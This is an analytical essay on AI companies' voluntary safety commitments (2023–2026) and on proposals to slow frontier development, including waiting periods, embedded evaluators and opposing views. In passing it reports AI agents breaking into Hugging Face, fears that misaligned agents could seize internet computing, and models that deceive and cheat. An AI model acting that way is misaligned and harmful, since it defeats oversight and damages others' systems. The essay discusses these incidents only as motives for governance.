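In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight similar voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Several commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time. The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

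In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

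| Practice | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | Test major new models before release, with attacks by staff and outside experts | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment |
| Outside checks | Outside experts join the testing, and companies encourage people to report flaws | Consider outside evaluations where appropriate | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
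| Oversight inside the company | No specific promise | Assign responsibility and resources for following the framework | An internal checking team and an independent board committee |
| Publication | Report each significant new model's capabilities and limits | Publish a safety framework | No promise |
| Protection of unreleased models from theft | Invest in security | Same, listed as existing good practice | No specific promise |
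| Stopping | No promise | Don't develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the company's thresholds | No promise |
| Sharing information | With governments and other companies | With governments and other trusted parties | Regular meetings on standards |
| Deadline | None for most promises | February 2025 for the framework | None at first, then December 2026 and January 2027 |

The accord is stronger on checking and the role of the board than the earlier promises, and weaker on publication and stopping. All six signatories had already accepted the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control, but the accord, signed two years later, doesn't repeat it.

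The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, wrote in its newsletter that a key goal of some safety advocates had been to get frontier developers to adopt and follow policies like those in the Seoul commitments. But in the story's headline, it called voluntary commitments insufficient.

### Did companies keep them?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the 2023 commitments. It scored all 16 companies by checking their public statements and documents against detailed criteria based on the eight commitments, so a company could earn points only for what it had disclosed.

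OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

The study measures how much of its compliance a company has shown publicly, which is not quite the same as how well it has kept its commitments. The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their models, since companies have good reason to keep the details of their security private, and Wang and colleagues could not give credit for work they couldn't see. Some of the 16 companies also build less powerful models than OpenAI does, so parts of the commitments mattered less to them.

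That is a serious problem for the accord, though. Two years after the 2023 commitments, independent researchers couldn't tell whether most of the companies had kept one of their central promises to the White House, even though those commitments included some public reporting. If the auditors' findings under the 2026 accord stay private, a similar study in 2028 would have even less evidence. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they are meeting their public commitments in a form that others can verify.

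Of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework, 12 had done so by the end of 2025. Every company that signed the later White House accord eventually published one. xAI had only a draft by the February deadline and finished its framework in August. Anyone could see that it was late because the commitment was clear and had a deadline.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practices of all the others would have scored only 52%. Most of the frameworks did not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specify which capabilities would make the company pause development. Without these, the promise made in Seoul to stop is hard to break, because each company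 decides its own thresholds and whether a model has crossed them.

The criteria are demanding, and an accelerationist might reasonably ask whether rules for aircraft or nuclear power suit a technology that changes every few months. But the companies themselves had promised to set the missing thresholds.

People can disagree about whether a company has broken even a fairly plain promise. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by publishing its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no official body existed to decide who was right.

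### The Paris Call

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, six weeks after the White House accord. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society groups, including LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded.

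Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the earlier list of signatories but leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company, for a total of nine countries and nine companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

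Some of the promises are stronger than those in the accord. Developers committed to mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which would give governments a role that the accord does not.

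The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers would support evaluations by independent experts where these are proportionate to the risk, and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows outside evaluations could sign this without changing anything, and one that doesn't could say that an evaluation was not appropriate. The signatories mostly recognised the value of sharing information about incidents and agreed to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

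The declaration sets no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth. SaferAI, whose director had helped grade the Seoul frameworks harshly, still signed it. Signing is a reasonable choice for a safety group with no better option, so even a safety advocate's signature doesn't show satisfaction with the terms.

In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for "responsible development", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Like the statement "AI should be safe", their call for a "human-centred approach" commits a company to little.

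### Why companies sign

A company might sign a voluntary commitment because it agrees with the practice. It might also sign to please a government, protect its reputation or avoid a law, or because it already does what it is promising. Comparing which companies signed which commitments helps to separate these explanations.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
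|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes, later | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Four of the six companies that promised Trump outside audits did not sign a weaker promise of outside evaluation for Macron. This suggests that belief in outside evaluation was not their main reason for signing the accord, although they may have objected to other parts of the Paris text, especially the part about obeying national standards. It is also much harder to refuse a president in person, when his government can help or hurt a company, than to skip a declaration that the US wouldn't sign. Microsoft's absence from the accord doesn't show that it opposes audits, since the White House may not have asked it to sign.

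Reputation also mattered. Zuckerberg said the purpose was to assure the American public that the technology was trustworthy, TechSpot reported. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that expects such claims would want an audit it could cite in court.

Concern for reputation can make companies behave well even if their motives are selfish. It works best when outsiders can see the results, but under the accord a company can choose to announce only its favourable audits.

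A wish to avoid legislation would explain fairly well why the companies signed when they did. Thirteen days before the signing, a coalition of safety groups had asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. The accord offered voluntary audits, while Trump continued to oppose legislation. This explanation doesn't fit Anthropic, whose own draft bill included outside assessments. It better fits companies that had fought state bills, but they too signed a text that mentions future regulation.

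The companies were also already doing some of what they promised. SB 53 required the largest developers to follow their published safety frameworks and describe how they use third parties. OpenAI's board had had a safety committee since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI later announced agreements with embedded evaluators that go well beyond hiring an auditor. The accord probably changed little for these two companies.

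The accord is a bigger change for the other companies. Outside audits of a company's controls, as opposed to tests of a single model, were not routine in the industry, and neither were independent board committees for AI safety. Such a committee may have little power. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its directors can restrain him only as far as he lets them.

The companies, at least those other than Anthropic, probably signed more because of pressure and a wish to avoid a law than out of conviction. The accord is still some evidence of agreement. In 2024, Meta and Google opposed a bill that included compulsory yearly audits, and Andreessen Horowitz complained that auditors had no standards to apply. Two years later, Meta and Google promised to hire auditors and help write the standards. If they do both, they will find it harder to argue that audits are impractical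 when Congress next considers requiring them.

The two sides don't agree on enforcement. Amodei and Trump signed the same document, but Amodei's company wants a law and Trump thinks the companies should police themselves. The first hard case will come when an auditor finds a serious fault shortly before a launch. The company will then have to either delay the launch or explain to its own board why it didn't, and the public may never learn which it chose.

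## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Later that month, leading companies signed the White House accord, promising audits but not a slowdown. Safety advocates and accelerationists disagree most about pace, so they find it harder to agree on practices meant to slow AI down than on DNA screening or a ban on nudification apps.

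### From outside testing to a slower pace

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began with a less contentious request. On 17 June, they called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a memo on regulation that summer. Constantin's *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026) found that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single body to set standards, certify that companies met them, and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

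Hassabis and Amodei disagreed about how much power the American government should have. Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would test the most advanced models (PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Amodei wanted something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. In his memo *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that transparency laws had been right when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but were no longer enough. Under his proposal, outsiders would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of one of these risks and with protections against political favouritism.

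In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not say when anyone should use it.

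People disagreed about what "pace" meant. In comments collected by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it unless the driver could turn the engine off. Another commenter liked the general idea but did not know how anyone would measure the speed limit.

Amodei called for an actual slowdown in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei worried that in 6–12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

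Some evidence supports the first reason. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Neither result shows that AI can build its successor on its own, and Amodei agrees that it can't yet.

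Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a six-month pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models deceive and cheat, so researchers could use an extra year or two to find out why. This answers one of the best objections to a pause, that nobody would know what to do with the time.

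He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Altman wrote that progress would still be rapid, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be," and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

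This was a surprising statement from the head of OpenAI, whose president was a leading donor to the accelerationists' election campaign. But Altman agreed to a slower pace without giving a number or a date. It would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken a promise to keep a pace "slower than it otherwise could be", because nobody can observe how fast the company would have gone without the promise.

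### Amodei's ladder of international agreements

No American limit would bind Chinese developers. Amodei therefore described four possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries, which Huamani and Chan list from the most feasible to the least:

1. Ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons or helping users to produce them.
2. Test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body.
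3. Set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. Substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it.

Governments would give up the least by accepting the ban on dangerous uses, since few of them want terrorists to have biological weapons. They would give up more by accepting testing, which could delay a launch and might require a country to show its best models to foreigners. A limit on self-improvement would restrict the research that each government hopes will keep it ahead.

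Amodei argued that slowing this research from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison works well for motives but less well for verification, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a data centre is being used to answer customers' questions or to design a better model.

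Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the cooperation needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggested that governments hold companies responsible for AI's risks and limit the electricity and water available to their data centres. A government could do either without a treaty.

The US and Chinese governments have taken a smaller step than any on the ladder. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline lets each government warn the other without requiring either to stop anything.

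### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei published that essay on 30 November. It outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and limits on models that are too capable for their safeguards. The government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. Amodei also wanted states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Only weeks earlier, a leaked Anthropic draft bill had angered safety groups because it would have overridden state powers.

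The speed limit was the newest part. Like Narayanan, Amodei noted that recursive self-improvement covers very different activities, from tidying up training data to building a successor without human help. He proposed a waiting period to draw a line between them. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait.

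Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, its staff can still use the model for safety and security work.

Suppose Anthropic finishes training such a model on 1 March. Under its own rule, the model could start helping with capability research on 15 March. The proposed law would delay this until sometime between 30 April and 30 May. Researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the delay would slow their work rather than stop it.

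How much time this would gain depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose research goes 1.8 times as fast with the old model as with no AI, and twice as fast with the new one. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take 12.6 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait for the new model would set researchers back only 1.4 days. If research instead went twice as fast with the old model and ten times as fast with the new one, the same wait would set them back 11.2 days.

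A waiting period therefore imposes little burden when progress is gradual and much more when it suddenly accelerates. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to be a light burden, while people who fear that it will should expect the rule to help when it matters most. In theory, this makes a waiting period one of the better candidates for a practice both groups could accept on pace, though it would not persuade someone who agrees with Andreessen that any deceleration causes deaths.

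The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, estimated the delay with a more detailed model. The table gives the median results from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

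These estimates are very uncertain. The figures for 60–90 days also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. According to Parekh, Amodei called six weeks a long time because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But in Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest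 of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

### What a regulator could measure

Lifland and colleagues had proposed several other limits in August, a week or so after the employees' letter.

| Limit | What a company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Spend all its computing power on running models for customers |
| Shares of computing power | Spend, for example, at least 70% on customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes |
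| Older models for AI research | Use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier |
| Maximum risk | Keep the risk, as outside assessors estimate it, below a set level |

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. With the shares in the table, a company would have at most 5% left for making its models more capable. Auditors would check that the company had published nearly all its code and results, so they wouldn't need to decide whether a project was really safety research. Having to publish would discourage the company from hiding valuable capability research in the safety budget, though it could also help competitors.

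The rule about older models works like Amodei's waiting period but lasts much longer. An auditor could check when a model finished training, much as British inspectors can check how many days a laboratory has kept an embryo. The auditor would also have to find out which staff used the model and what for, which is harder.

A maximum level of risk is the limit closest to what safety advocates care about, but also the hardest to measure. Two assessors could reach very different figures, as the forecasters in the 2023 study did. Lifland and colleagues gave the example of less than 1% existential risk per month, but a company at that limit would still create a risk of about 11% over a year. By December, Lifland preferred limits on computing power to Amodei's proposal to block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities.

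Some safety advocates want much more than these proposals. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if China seemed determined to race. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

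In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Häggström assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would lead to dangerous AI. Even if each wait stopped all research, six waits would delay it by only 84 days.

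### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, unlike the speed limit, don't require a company to slow down. Amodei proposed in September that developers give outsiders offices, badges and company laptops so they can check whether the developers follow their safety practices. These evaluators would examine both the training process and the finished models, and report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

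Both companies have since made agreements. Anthropic described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* in October, and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
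| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

Anthropic's arrangement gives METR broader access and stronger rights to publish, though Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights. OpenAI's arrangement includes more organisations, so it depends less on one group's judgement. A company may have good reasons to redact a report, such as protecting trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but it matters more whether a reader could still learn that a safeguard had failed. "Confidential information" could cover much more than a narrow redaction, depending on how OpenAI uses the power.

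Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's wider plan. He warned that a "handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would agree on standards and decide how fast the technology should advance. He especially criticized letting them do this under a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Gomez competes with these companies, but his objection doesn't depend on that.

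Altman had already said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption or a new law to act on safety. Amodei's November proposal relies more on legislation than on a private agreement, and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Congress would write the rules, which answers part of Gomez's objection, but people in other countries would have no vote on them.

Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that until companies settled and published their commitments, independent auditing would be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move. She also wanted scientifically valid tests, because regulation is weaker without them. The published terms address part of her criticism, and Anthropic has no veto, so it doesn't fully control what METR reports. But the access is still voluntary, and giving an evaluator a laptop and a badge doesn't ensure that its tests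 measure the right thing.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. Karpf replied in a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. This is the best of the criticisms, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot fine it or stop a launch. Amodei's proposed law would make access compulsory and let the government block a dangerous model, so he seems to accept that voluntary access isn't enough.

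Safety advocates and accelerationists can both use evaluators' findings. Lifland supports compulsory access for evaluators because outsiders could then see whether a company was automating its research. An accelerationist might welcome evidence that a company is managing its risks without a regulator. Huamani and Chan found that the industry had mostly received the idea of evaluator access well, and OpenAI's agreements suggest that a company can accept it while its president funds a campaign for light regulation. Breaches would also be fairly easy to spot, because an evaluator who lost access could tell the public.

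### Sacks, Huang and the case against slowing down

David Sacks, who left his post as White House AI czar in March but still leads the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He wrote that because they were the frontier, the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But he wanted them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", or for an approval process that would supersede product liability. He also questioned METR's independence.

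Sacks is right that no law forces Anthropic to train its next model, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. Anthropic's own waiting period supports this objection. Amodei thinks every frontier developer should wait 60 to 90 days, but his company adopted only 14. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Karpf is less sympathetic and points out that Amodei, despite his worries, did not delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

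The charge that the companies want a cartel is a version of the capture argument. But slowing the frontier would let smaller companies catch up, which a cartel would normally try to prevent. The charge would be more convincing if the rules also made it harder for smaller companies to reach the frontier, or restricted open models, which anyone can download and modify.

In July, Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting this. On the All-In Podcast, he criticised efforts to label Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft. American start-ups build on these models, and he said the label would put "a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He added that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". Open models are also a problem for a speed limit,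 although that dispute was not about pacing. Once a developer has released a model for download, nobody can make every user wait 60 days before using it for AI research.

Competition with China is the other main objection. In June, Sacks warned that overregulation could cost the United States its lead, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). If China did not slow down at all, a two-month delay to the automation of American AI research would use up about a fifth to a third of that lead. The many years of delay that Lifland wants would use up all of it, so he also wants an agreement with China.

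Lifland and colleagues replied in August that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This would reduce how much of their lead American companies lose in a short delay, but the argument is less convincing for longer delays, since Chinese companies also do their own research. Amodei would combine pacing with tighter export controls on China, which could preserve more of the lead.

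According to Parekh, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed with Amodei's September proposal within hours, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Parekh also says that Amodei and Huang have long disagreed about China and open models. Nvidia sells the chips that frontier developers need, so a slowdown or tighter export controls could reduce its sales. Huang nevertheless signed the accord later that month.

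Parekh writes that Washington called the September proposal a hoax. Sacks was more restrained in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, where he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." Supporters of e/acc object more fundamentally to any slowdown, so it doesn't matter much to them whether a company, Congress or a treaty imposes it. Andreessen's manifesto treats any delay as a cause of deaths, and Verdon has disputed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

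### Which part they reject

Some opponents reject a practice itself, while others object only to the reason for it or to making it compulsory. The table applies Sacks's September arguments to the speed limit Amodei proposed eleven weeks later.

| Practice | What its opponents reject |
|---|---|
| Outside audits | Mainly the legal force, since Trump and Huang signed an accord that promises audits |
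| Embedded evaluators | The legal force, though Sacks also doubts METR's independence |
| Approval before release | The legal force, because Sacks prefers product liability |
| A company's own waiting period | For Sacks, only the purpose, because he thinks the fears are becoming a panic |
| A compulsory waiting period | The legal force and the purpose |
| Limits agreed between companies | For Sacks, the practice itself if it needs an antitrust waiver |
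| Slower AI progress overall | For e/acc, the practice and the purpose |

The administration opposes a formal approval process but has kept models off the market when it wanted to. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Amodei's proposal would limit such decisions through a defined administrative process, and even a company that dislikes regulation might prefer that.

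Sacks and Amodei agree that a new AI law should not replace companies' existing liability for harm. Sacks thinks that product liability and market pressure already discipline developers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability is necessary but not sufficient.

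This agreement on liability has legal force because a court can make a company pay. But it applies only after someone has suffered harm, and people can still disagree about what a victim must prove. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care. From 9 December 2026, European rules treat software as a product under strict liability, so a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Neither approach would help much with the disaster that safety advocates fear most, since a company can't compensate people for human extinction.
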